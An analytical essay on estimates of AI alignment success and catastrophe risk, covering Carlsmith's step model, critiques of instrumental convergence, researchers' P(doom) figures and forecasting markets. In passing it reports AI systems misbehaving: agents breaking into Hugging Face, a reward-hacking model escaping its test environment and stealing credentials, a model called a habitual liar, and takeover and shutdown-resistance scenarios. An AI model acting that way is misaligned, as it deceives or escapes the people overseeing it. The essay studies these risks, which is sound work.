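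People who estimated both the steps and the total provide a little evidence that multiplying steps gives lower figures than estimating the total directly. Kokotajlo's six step estimates multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their stated total was 1%. Soares thought his own 77% was too low, partly because it came from multiplying steps.

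That last difference could come from using medians. If one forecaster answers two questions with 10% and 10%, another with 10% and 90%, and a third with 90% and 10%, multiplying each forecaster's answers gives 1%, 9% and 9%. The median of those results is 9%, but multiplying the median answers gives 1%. Comparing group medians therefore can't replace the right test, which is to ask each forecaster whether multiplying gave a different answer from a direct estimate. Good Judgment did ask each superforecaster this.

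### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

Lifland thought the report should have covered how the world would reach safety as well as how a catastrophe would come about. He pointed out that players of strategy games often think in terms of "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly sure to win. For AI, a comparable position might be one in which the major developers have agreed to slow down and safe systems stop anyone from building unsafe ones.

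He thinks that asking about disaster leads people to picture one system or one developer. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing an AI that takes over. The world is safe only if all ten avoid this, and the chance of that is 35%, but someone who pictures a typical developer will find disaster unlikely.

The choice of steps can change the total even if nobody makes a mistake about any of them. In this invented example, a forecaster gives every step a 70% chance, assuming that the steps above it in the same column have happened:

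| Steps to disaster | Steps to safety |
|---|---|
| Safe systems prove much harder to build than unsafe ones | Researchers find a method that keeps powerful AI safe |
| Some developer deploys an unsafe system | Every leading developer adopts the method |
| The system escapes its operators' control | The method keeps working as AI becomes more capable |
| Attempts to regain control fail | No later developer abandons it |
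| **All four: 24%** | **All four: 24%** |

A reader of the left column would conclude that the risk of disaster is 24%. A reader of the right column would see a 24% chance of safety and might conclude that the risk is 76%. They differ, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same, because the first reader counts the other 52% of futures as safe and the second counts them as disasters. Neither sequence is complete in those futures. For example, an unsafe system might escape and people might manage to shut it down, or one developer might ignore the safe method and be lucky. If the forecaster thinks that half of those futures end badly, the total risk is 50%, whichever column the reader uses.

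Carlsmith's appendix includes versions in "positive" terms, but they don't resolve this objection. Each positive step is the negation of a step towards disaster, and any one of them is enough for safety. In the three-step version, he gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be possible by 2070, a 65% chance that alignment won't be much harder if they are possible, and an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment is much harder. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.35 + 0.65 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.80), or about 95%. He had made his figures consistent across the versions, so this had to agree with his original 5% estimate for catastrophe.

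Carlsmith replied to Lifland that the probability of a good future was too broad a question for his report, because it would bring in misuse of obedient AI, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland answered that, even for obvious catastrophes, one needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. This seems right for a forecast of whether alignment succeeds in time, since a disaster avoided in 2069 could still happen in 2071. *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that also multiplies steps, organises its estimate around the ways humanity might survive.

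### Whether misaligned AI would seek that much power

The whole chain depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with many different goals may end up seeking power because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith restated his argument in a 2025 book chapter with essentially the same six premises, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses that version to argue against the claim.

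Thorstad accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but denies that they would therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. He writes that money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems wanting power so much, or caring so little about people, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

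Ordinary misalignment would not be enough for that. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad agrees that training can give systems faulty goals and that developers may not notice. But he finds no example close to the scale required, and many of the examples people cite involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

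Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would act as the AI does in a scenario of Stuart Russell's, where a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, but it doesn't show what a far more capable system would do under pressure to get results. One of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in recognised a limit and carried on anyway. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that people who predict catastrophe have to show that the motivation would be missing.

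Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent moves between states and values some more than others. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on lets it reach many others. Most ways of shuffling the agent's values among the states favour staying on. Thorstad objects that developers don't choose an AI's values by shuffling them. He adds that the same reasoning would have most agents enter a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where they could count sheep for ever. If we think a clever AI would stay out of Dreamland, we also have reason to doubt that counting states can predict whether it would resist shutdown.

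According to Thorstad, instrumental convergence supports both the alignment-difficulty step and the claim that misaligned systems will seek power. A sceptic of instrumental convergence therefore has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The later steps assume that safe systems are much harder to build, and under that assumption, much of the doubt about whether AI will seek power should already be gone.

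As a reviewer, Thorstad put nearly all of this doubt into alignment difficulty. He gave that step 0.1%, and substituting that figure alone would reduce Carlsmith's 5% total to about 0.01%. His papers don't justify a figure that low. They argue that nobody has established the claim about motives, but an unproven claim can still be fairly likely. Garfinkel also found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report, but he gave alignment difficulty 15%, which would reduce Carlsmith's total to about 2%.

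## Published estimates by individual researchers

Most figures that journalists quote come from individual researchers, who give them in interviews, blog posts and comments, usually with only a sentence or two of explanation. The table separates what each person said about alignment from what they said about catastrophe. The figures from before 2025 are of historical interest, because models were much weaker then.

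| Who and when | On alignment | On catastrophe | Time limit and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville, 2024 | Lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible | Close to 100%: civilisation destroyed | No date; assumes somebody builds it |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI, 2025 | No figure | No figure, but he expects everyone to die | If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
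| Nate Soares, MIRI, 2021 | 95%: safe systems are much harder to build | 77% or more: existential catastrophe | By 2070 |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2023 | No figure | 10–20%: AI takeover | If companies deploy transformative AI within ten years and follow a plan he described |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2026 | No figure | About 35%: AI takeover | Within ten years |
| Michael Dickens, blogger, March 2026 | Success would be luck | At least 25%: extinction | On the current trajectory; no date |
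| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | No figure | 25%: things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, 2023 | No figure | 22%: AI takeover | No date |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board, September 2026 | Expects permanent loss of control without more robust alignment | No figure | If people build superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | No plan yet for superintelligence | Over 10%: extinction | Within a decade |
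| Jan Leike, Anthropic, 2026 | Solvable but not solved | No figure | None given |
| Rohin Shah, then at UC Berkeley, 2019 | No figure | About 10%: catastrophe from AI working against humans | If people worried about the long-term future do nothing extra |
| David Dalrymple, ARIA, January 2026 | Much easier than he had thought | 5–8%: extinction | Even with no further progress on alignment |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2023 | "Basically solved" (Pope) | About 1%: AI takeover | No date |
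| Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of FAR.AI, 2025 | Existing tools will probably be enough | No figure | If work continues at about its present level |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta, by 2024 | No figure | Under 0.01%: extinction | None given |

The alignment column contains no probability of success. The closest figure is Soares's 95%, from his comments on Carlsmith's report, but it is about how hard it is to build safe systems.

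P(doom) can include risks other than alignment failure, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the probability that technical alignment will succeed. Alex Turner, whose mathematical work on power-seeking Thorstad criticised, resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026), he put P(doom) at 25% even though he thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected. He and Shapira also discussed misuse as a route to doom, which better alignment would do little to prevent.

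### The pessimists and the objection to P(doom)

Yudkowsky's main claim, which he and Soares argue in their 2025 book, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. According to Transformer, he fears that developers won't have enough time to learn from their failures before AGI arrives. Because his main claim is conditional, getting an overall probability of doom would also require him to estimate the chance that governments stop companies from building superintelligence.

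Suppose somebody is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will prevent it. Their P(doom) is 57%. If a treaty raises the chance of prevention to 80%, their P(doom) falls to 19%. A listener who heard only the two totals might think alignment had become much easier, even though this person's view of alignment hasn't changed.

The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* mentions that Yudkowsky dislikes the use of P(doom). His colleague Max Harms detests it too, and explained why in his reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had criticised the book's authors for overconfidence. Harms answered that the blogger knew almost nothing about the experience behind their estimates. Harms would rather people used probability to discuss ideas than argued over whose final number is right. That is good advice for a debate,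 but a government deciding whether to restrict AI still has to act on some view of the odds.

The same essay describes a simplified story common on LessWrong, in which everyone dies if the first incredibly powerful AI is unaligned, and life is close to utopia if it is aligned. P(doom) and the probability of alignment failure are equal only if that story is true.

Yampolskiy's near-certainty depends heavily on the length of time he considers. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that controlling a superintelligence for ever would require software that never makes a serious mistake, and compared this to building a perpetual-motion machine. Even a small yearly risk adds up to near-certainty over an unlimited period. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 500 years is below 1%. His figure is therefore compatible with a low risk over the next decade.

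Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, reasons from how companies behave. He contrasts the Apollo programme, whose engineers planned for remote possibilities, with the world's response to COVID, and finds that alignment work looks more like the COVID response. He writes that AI capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety, and that companies make safety commitments but drop them when they become inconvenient. He also thinks these companies keep pessimists out of senior positions, and knows of nobody at a leading company whose P(doom) is above 50%.

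Dickens says he could accept a figure below 25% if companies were still racing but took the difficulties seriously and invested accordingly. He doesn't explain why his evidence supports a minimum of 25% rather than 10% or 60%. In Carlsmith's terms, nearly all of that evidence concerns the competence profile. Careless companies could still succeed if the problem turned out to be easy, so he also needs an argument that it is hard.

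### Shlegeris's two figures

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave his earlier estimate alongside a 2023 talk about what an AI company should do if it were about to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy). In his scenario, the company could not safely wait, because a rival's AI might cause a catastrophe first.

In his account, a straightforward training plan can fail in two ways. The people judging the model's answers may miss something that the model knows, so that training rewards it for manipulating them. Or the model may behave well during training and turn on its makers once it has real power. He proposed using other AI systems to help judge the answers. He also wanted developers to test how the model behaves when it believes it could do something catastrophic.

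Shlegeris later added a note saying he had been far too relaxed in the talk. If companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, he put the chance of AI takeover at 10–20%. That had seemed low to him because his estimate used to be much higher. He suggested aiming for about 1% through coordination, for instance by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year, and by finding much better arguments that a system is safe.

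In a 2026 comment on the Summit on Existential Security survey, he put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. This figure doesn't assume that transformative AI arrives, or that companies follow his plan. Dropping the first assumption should lower the estimate, since a takeover is very unlikely without the technology. If he gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2036, his 35% would imply a risk of about 44% in the cases where it arrives.

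So the rise must have another cause. Shlegeris may expect companies to be less careful than his plan requires, and in 2023 he already thought something riskier than the plan was likely. He may also have lost confidence in the plan. The 2026 comment doesn't make clear which explanation is right, so it would be wrong to say that his estimate of one fixed risk has doubled.

The comment does help compare Shlegeris with Hubinger. Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% if AI takes over. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's estimate of the chance of takeover gives roughly 9%, close to Hubinger's "over 10%" for extinction. But Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, so Hubinger is somewhat more worried about extinction than this comparison suggests.

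### Leike, Amodei and Christiano

Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, which is why he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. But he thinks the field is still "on easy mode", and Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expects many current methods to break down when systems reach that level. So evidence from today's models can lower the estimated risk from current methods, but it doesn't settle much about superintelligence.

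That easy period may be ending. In September 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". If Leike is right, how well alignment methods work on the next few generations of models should be more informative than their success so far.

Amodei, for a similar reason, expects trouble particularly when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they will then have many more ways to act, including hiding what they do. His 25% estimate that things go "really, really badly" is hard to compare with other estimates because the phrase could cover extinction, a dictatorship or a severe but temporary disaster, and he gave no date.

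In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. Much of the 46% comes from outcomes other than takeover. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. The two statements could reflect the same view, even though the second sounds more pessimistic, because the 22% also covers futures in which researchers do make alignment more robust.

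*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, estimates how much alignment work remains. Its author compares the effort required with past engineering projects, and judges that AI safety is harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. He guesses that the work is 10–20% done and that, at the present rate, researchers won't finish before superintelligence arrives. Readers could infer little about the odds of success from the percentage alone, because the odds also depend on the deadline and the rate of progress. His estimate of doom has nevertheless fallen over the past five years, because large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) were easier to align than he had feared.

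### Researchers who expect alignment to work

In a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Rohin Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would not cause an existential catastrophe by working against humans, even if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. That condition makes his estimate unusual. He expected ordinary AI researchers to notice problems and fix them as they appeared. On his estimate, further work by people concerned about the long-term future could reduce this risk by at most about ten percentage points.

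Quintin Pope went further in an October 2023 debate with Shapira, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, saying that alignment was basically solved. Shapira replied that good behaviour in today's systems might be weak evidence about much more capable ones, just as someone studying fish and beavers a million years ago would have had no reason to expect a species to reach the Moon. In an essay that year, Pope and Nora Belrose put the chance of AI takeover at about 1%, arguing that developers can inspect and alter a neural network in ways that nobody can with a human mind.

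Pope had also written a long reply to Yudkowsky, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Part of his answer was that developers shouldn't reward AI systems for bad actions. A reader asked whether he would still be optimistic if somebody did. That question is mostly about misuse, and a researcher could concede the point without changing the 1% estimate for accidental takeover.

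*Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, makes the fullest recent case for optimism but gives no numerical estimate. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He finds current models "really nice and somewhat naive" and thinks they learn what is good from human text before developers train them further.

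His evidence includes a test by the safety group Apollo Research, in which an AI trading agent made an illegal trade after hints from its managers. Such behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it and became nearly universal when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso infers that the agent was trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by using a lie detector to guide its training.

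He takes seriously the objection that models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to keep a plot from showing in their written reasoning, where nobody had seen them plan a takeover. This is a decent argument about the models he was describing, but it gets weaker as models get better at hiding their plans.

Later evidence also counts against his claim that models exploited flaws in their training less than he expected and were improving with each release. Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in August 2026, with a model that had learned to exploit its reward system. In simulated cyber tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. That experiment was controlled, but a month earlier agents had broken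 into a real company, Hugging Face.

On a page for MATS, a research training programme, Garriga-Alonso says that alignment is solved "for models in the current paradigm" but that future models still carry some risk. He also told a researcher at Anthropic that current investment seemed to be enough, but that everyone would be in "terrible shape" if all alignment work stopped. So a funder could accept his argument and keep paying for existing work.

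Garriga-Alonso hopes each generation of AI will help align the next. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default?*, Simon Lermen objected that humanity may get only one chance and that current methods are too weak for far more capable systems. The disagreement depends partly on whether one model could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Garriga-Alonso thinks new models cost too much and improve too gradually for that.

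LeCun, a founder of modern machine learning, argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. Writers usually quote this as a probability below 0.01%. The estimate reflects his doubt that there is a danger to prevent, so it isn't evidence that alignment research will succeed.

### How Dalrymple's estimate fell

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, directed a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. He had planned for powerful AI systems that nobody could trust, so the programme aimed to confine them and accept only work that came with a mathematical proof of its correctness.

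According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, his P(doom) was above 70% in 2022 and is now under 5%. Transformer reports that his estimate of extinction fell from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The two accounts are consistent if his estimate had already dropped before 2026, but P(doom) may cover more than extinction.

He explains this in *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour. From about 2016, he believed that an AI could become brilliant at strategy without learning morality, and he saw the game-playing system AlphaZero as strong evidence. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning almost all human concepts, including the concept of good, and making them more coherent. This would make alignment much easier than he had thought.

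He was persuaded mainly by long conversations with models. For years he asked himself whether each new model was becoming wise, and he answered no until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4. He called OpenAI's o3 a "pathological liar" and blamed its training. Developers could therefore still produce a badly aligned model, even if his general theory is correct.

Taking the middle of each range, he went from 45% to 6.5%. Under the rules of probability, a drop that large requires evidence about 12 times as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where AI causes its extinction. If a dangerous model would hold equally wise-sounding conversations, the evidence would be equally likely in both worlds and should not change the estimate.

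Vendrov writes in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either Dalrymple is right and technical alignment is basically solved, or language models have fooled someone who understood the danger unusually well. One reader doubted that anyone could get enough evidence that AI's current good behaviour would survive a major change in how AI works. Vendrov thinks that Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for experiments with language models, reached a view similar to Dalrymple's in a similar way. Another reader suspected that if Janus is mistaken, the cause is affection more than manipulation, since people who spend a long time with a subject often grow to love it and overlook its faults. The same explanation could apply to Dalrymple.

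Vendrov leaves out the less dramatic possibility that the models are sincere and well behaved, and that Dalrymple is wrong only about what happens when they become far more powerful. That would fit Leike's point about easy mode. Dalrymple warns people not to change their minds because of his confidence, since he can't pass on the evidence that convinced him.

He considered Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction, before Anthropic's Fable 5 put progress "back on track". A longer run of models that he judged worse would presumably raise his estimate, though he has named no threshold. Fable 5 generated the podcast's introduction, which discloses an obvious conflict of interest.

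His low figure also depends on what counts as doom. He regards the gradual disempowerment of biological humans as inevitable and not necessarily bad. The Summit survey grouped permanent disempowerment with extinction, so he might have to answer close to 100% if he took its wording literally. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* attributes to him the view that some models will "more likely than not" stay aligned as they improve themselves. That is a much weaker claim than a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. For both to hold, most alignment failures would have to be survivable or be caught by other safeguards.

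### The dispute of September 2026

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the probability that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He was publicly supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, who resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

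Hubinger's estimate was a personal opinion rather than a company forecast, and it was not unusual. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who doesn't work for Anthropic, had already estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Elon Musk had given estimates as high as 20%. Many people still took Hubinger's figure as either a public relations blunder or an attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

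His comments on alignment were more informative than the percentage. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to do so. But he considers the risk from existing models low. Both could be true if, as the March 2026 post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* suggests, more capable models have also become better aligned, but the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

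Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. An aviation engineer could base such a number on component tests and crash records. Hubinger has no comparable data on superintelligence, and a researcher may say 10% partly to express deep uncertainty.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in October with *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a repost of a 2024 essay with a new introduction. They argue that P(doom) figures come from no validated method, so a government cannot properly justify restricting people's freedom because of one. The same complaint applies if a government uses Dalrymple's 5% as a reason to leave AI companies alone, since it could not check that figure any more than Hubinger's 10%. They don't object to forecasting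 in general, and Narayanan advises a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI.

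## Forecasting-platform questions on solving alignment

Forecasting platforms answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because they publish the rules for settling each question, called resolution criteria, and record how accurate their users have been. On Metaculus, anyone can open an account and enter a probability that something will happen. The site displays the median as its "community prediction" and awards points after the question is settled, or "resolves", as Yes or No.

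Manifold, the other main source of alignment questions, is a prediction market that runs mostly on play money called mana. Users buy shares in Yes or No, and a Yes share pays one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.21 mana corresponds to a probability of 21%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying Yes shares, which pushes the price up.

People who stake more in a market have more influence on the price, whereas a poll of forecasters counts each person once, however sure they are. This weighting helps when many well-informed people trade, but with only ten traders a single bet can set the price. Traders also have little reason to correct small errors on distant questions. For example, someone who thinks an event priced at 5% can't happen by 2031 must tie up 95 mana for years to win 5.

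### The control problem and "weak" AGI

The broadest alignment question on Metaculus is *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* The median of 212 forecasts is 1% and the mean is 4.5%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. For example, if 90% of forecasters had answered 1%, the other 10% would have averaged 36%.

The control problem covers alignment and also other ways of keeping AI safe, such as restricting what it can do. *AI safety and timelines*, an essay for a Metaculus contest, gives the median in April 2022 as 10%. By September 2024 it was already down to 1%, according to the list of related questions beside Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*

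The deadline also moved closer, which could explain some of the apparent loss of confidence in alignment. In April 2022, the median date for weak AGI was 2037, about 15 years away. By September 2024, it was April 2028, less than four years away. Someone who thought researchers needed 20 years could have lowered their estimate over that period without learning anything new about alignment.

The level of capability that sets the deadline is also fairly low. In *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested and publicly known of?*, Metaculus counts a single system as AGI if it passes four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. The hardest is probably a Turing test, which requires the system to pass for a human in a typed conversation. A system could pass all four and still be unable to do most jobs, let alone take over the world. In mid-2026,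 the median Metaculus forecast for this milestone was September 2027.

A 1% chance of solving the control problem before weak AGI arrives is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe. Researchers might find a solution after weak AGI but before superintelligence, which would be in time even though the question would resolve No. In April 2022, the median forecast for that gap was about six months, so this possibility hardly mattered. On a similar question in mid-2026, the median was 28 months, with a range from eight months to almost ten years. Alignment might also be good enough to prevent a takeover without anyone calling it a solution.

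Metaculus users evidently don't expect failure to be fatal in most cases. In mid-2026, 168 of them gave a median of 1% for human extinction within five years of AGI. If the problem is unsolved in 99 of every 100 futures and extinction follows in one of them, only about 1% of failures lead to extinction that soon. The two questions may use different definitions of AGI, and extinction is only one kind of catastrophe. In April 2022, Metaculus forecasts implied a 4% chance that AI would kill nearly everyone this century, but users gave a 41% chance that superintelligence, if it came, would not have a positive outcome.

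### Who decides that alignment is solved

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. NMorrison (2023) turned this goal into a Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment*, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The forecast was 1% in September 2025, with 215 forecasters, and the question was still open at 1% in June 2026, with 218.

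This question is easy to settle because anyone can check whether OpenAI has made an announcement. But OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work, or find one without announcing it, and a solution from Anthropic wouldn't count. OpenAI also broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, so it has had little reason since then to declare that it met the team's goal.

Manifold users had opened their own markets on the team. In one, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, 108 traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would come to think the team had succeeded. The market would also resolve No if the team dissolved before then. If Yudkowsky died, the market's creator said, it would resolve "N/A", with no winner. In May 2024 the creator resolved it No after some hesitation, having decided that a retweet by Yudkowsky was enough evidence of his view.

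The market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* had 163 traders and resolved No the same week. Its creator had reserved the right to judge what counted as significant. The two results came about ten months after the team started, and they are much better evidence about how committed OpenAI was to the team than about how hard alignment is.

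*Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence before 2030?* has more detailed criteria. OpenAI's leaders must claim at least 95% confidence that their existing techniques would produce a safe superintelligence. Their claim can include a plan to develop further techniques along the way, but only if they unanimously agree that the plan will work. The market resolves No if they think the plan is merely a good enough bet to try.

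Manifold's market probability was 21% in September 2025, with 12 traders, up from 17% that April, with 11 traders. Users traded only 50 mana over those five months, a twentieth of what Manifold gives a new user. The company claims that its forecasts are within four percentage points of the true probability on average, but an average across all its markets is weak evidence that a market is accurate when so little trading can move it. The probability may be higher than on Metaculus because the deadline is later, or just because there are so few traders.

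A companion market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align a superintelligence*, covers statements made after 2027 and stood at 23%, with 24 traders. It would count as Yes if OpenAI admitted it needs more years. The two markets' probabilities add up to 44%, which implies at least a 56% chance that OpenAI will make neither statement clearly enough to count.

Seven traders had bet on *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* by April 2025. They gave 56% to an "intermediate" answer, that catastrophe is possible but enough focused work can prevent it. They gave 11% to the optimistic answer, that existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and 4% to the pessimistic one, that alignment is essentially unsolvable. The remaining 29% was for no official statement before 2030. Anthropic has written that in the pessimistic scenario people must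 not build very advanced AI, so the 4% partly reflects how unlikely a company is to condemn its main project.

In *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, ten traders gave a 35% chance that leading developers and AIs would agree on a clear safety plan within a year of AGI. The question's creator intends to settle it mainly by asking three leading AI systems whether at least 90% of the developers agree. Misaligned systems would have an obvious reason to answer yes. The creator also plans to check the three systems' answers against what human experts are writing, and the resolution may depend mostly on that check.

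This market takes its starting date from a stricter Metaculus definition of AGI, which may still be too weak. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had only seven traders in April 2026, and they gave a 76% chance that its creator wouldn't regard the first qualifying system as real AGI. If the traders are right, the experts could agree on how to make the next system safe while knowing little about the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

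The word "solved" is hardest to define in will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (2024). Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions, such as those of ethics, that have no known correct answers to check against. An obedient AI that lacked it could still give people bad advice about what to value. In November 2025, 44 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 11%. The question closes on 1 January 2036, so the five years fit before then only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. In mid-2026, Metaculus users gave that roughly even odds.

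### Why AGI might turn out well

Traders on Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* choose among explanations for success. "Okay" means that people alive today don't die or suffer some other awful fate, and that the future achieves at least 20% of the best value it could have had. The market had 559 traders in March 2026, far more than any of the other Manifold markets on alignment described here. These were the leading specific explanations:

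| Reason AGI turns out well | Price |
|---|---|
| A simple method works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind | 17% |
| Ordinary alignment work by the leading developers succeeds before rivals catch up | 15% |
| AI systems do the alignment research | 13% |
| A new kind of AI that is easier to align overtakes today's methods | 9% |
| Progress is gradual enough for researchers to learn safely from each stage | 8% |
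| The world holds back powerful AI until people have found another route, such as enhancing human intelligence | 7% |
| People delay AI and solve alignment through a tremendous effort | 5% |
| Early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating | 5% |

The top three, which need no worldwide delay, add up to 45%, while the bottom three add up to 17%. A funder might find this comparison useful, but it doesn't show how likely a good outcome is, because a trader who gives AGI a 1% chance of turning out well could accept the same prices as one who gives it 90%.

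Yudkowsky wrote the stories on the list and warned readers about its length, pointing out that people assign more probability to an outcome when it is split into many separate stories. This is the reverse of his multiple-stage fallacy. The prices also change. The price for holding back powerful AI worldwide rose from 3% in Manifold's February figures to 7% in its March figures.

### Bets that only survivors can collect

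Nobody will award points for correctly predicting human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is 20% and enters a probability *q* under a logarithmic scoring rule. If people survive, the score is log(1 − *q*). If they don't, there is no score, which for the forecaster is the same as zero:

Expected score = 0.8 × log(1 − *q*) + 0.2 × 0

This is highest when *q* is zero, so a forecaster who cares only about points should forecast zero risk. Many people on Metaculus presumably answer honestly anyway, because they want the forecasts to be useful. But the scoring doesn't reward honesty here, so Metaculus' 1% forecast for extinction after AGI deserves less trust than its forecasts of ordinary events.

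Questions about success are biased in the opposite direction. Suppose researchers solve alignment in 30 futures out of 100, and half of the 70 failures kill everyone. People survive in 65 futures, and alignment has succeeded in 30 of those, or 46%. A trader who wants to make mana should therefore pay up to 0.46 for a share in success, despite believing the chance is 30%. The bias matters much less for the control-problem question, which should resolve when weak AGI appears, probably before any catastrophe.

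### Samotsvety's 25% and Metaculus' 2%

Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose members mostly joined because of strong track records on public platforms. In September 2022, Eli Lifland, one of its founders and later a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, collected estimates from 11 members. Most had read or at least skimmed the report, and the group had discussed it over several weekly meetings. Their combined estimate was a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI (Samotsvety, 2022). Individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

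Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds. If the remaining answers were 10% and 50%, for example, their odds would be 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, or 0.11 and 1. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, 0.33, which converts back to 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%.

Metaculus had no single equivalent question, but multiplying its forecasts for a global catastrophe, AI as the cause, and near-total loss of life gave about 2.6% in November 2021 and 4% in April 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with its organisers, put the Metaculus figure at 1.9% and compared it with the tournament's results.

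| Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, all 11 | Misaligned AI takeover | 25% |
| Samotsvety, five members less involved in effective altruism before joining | Misaligned AI takeover | 14% |
| Tournament specialists | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Metaculus | Extinction caused by AI | 1.9% |
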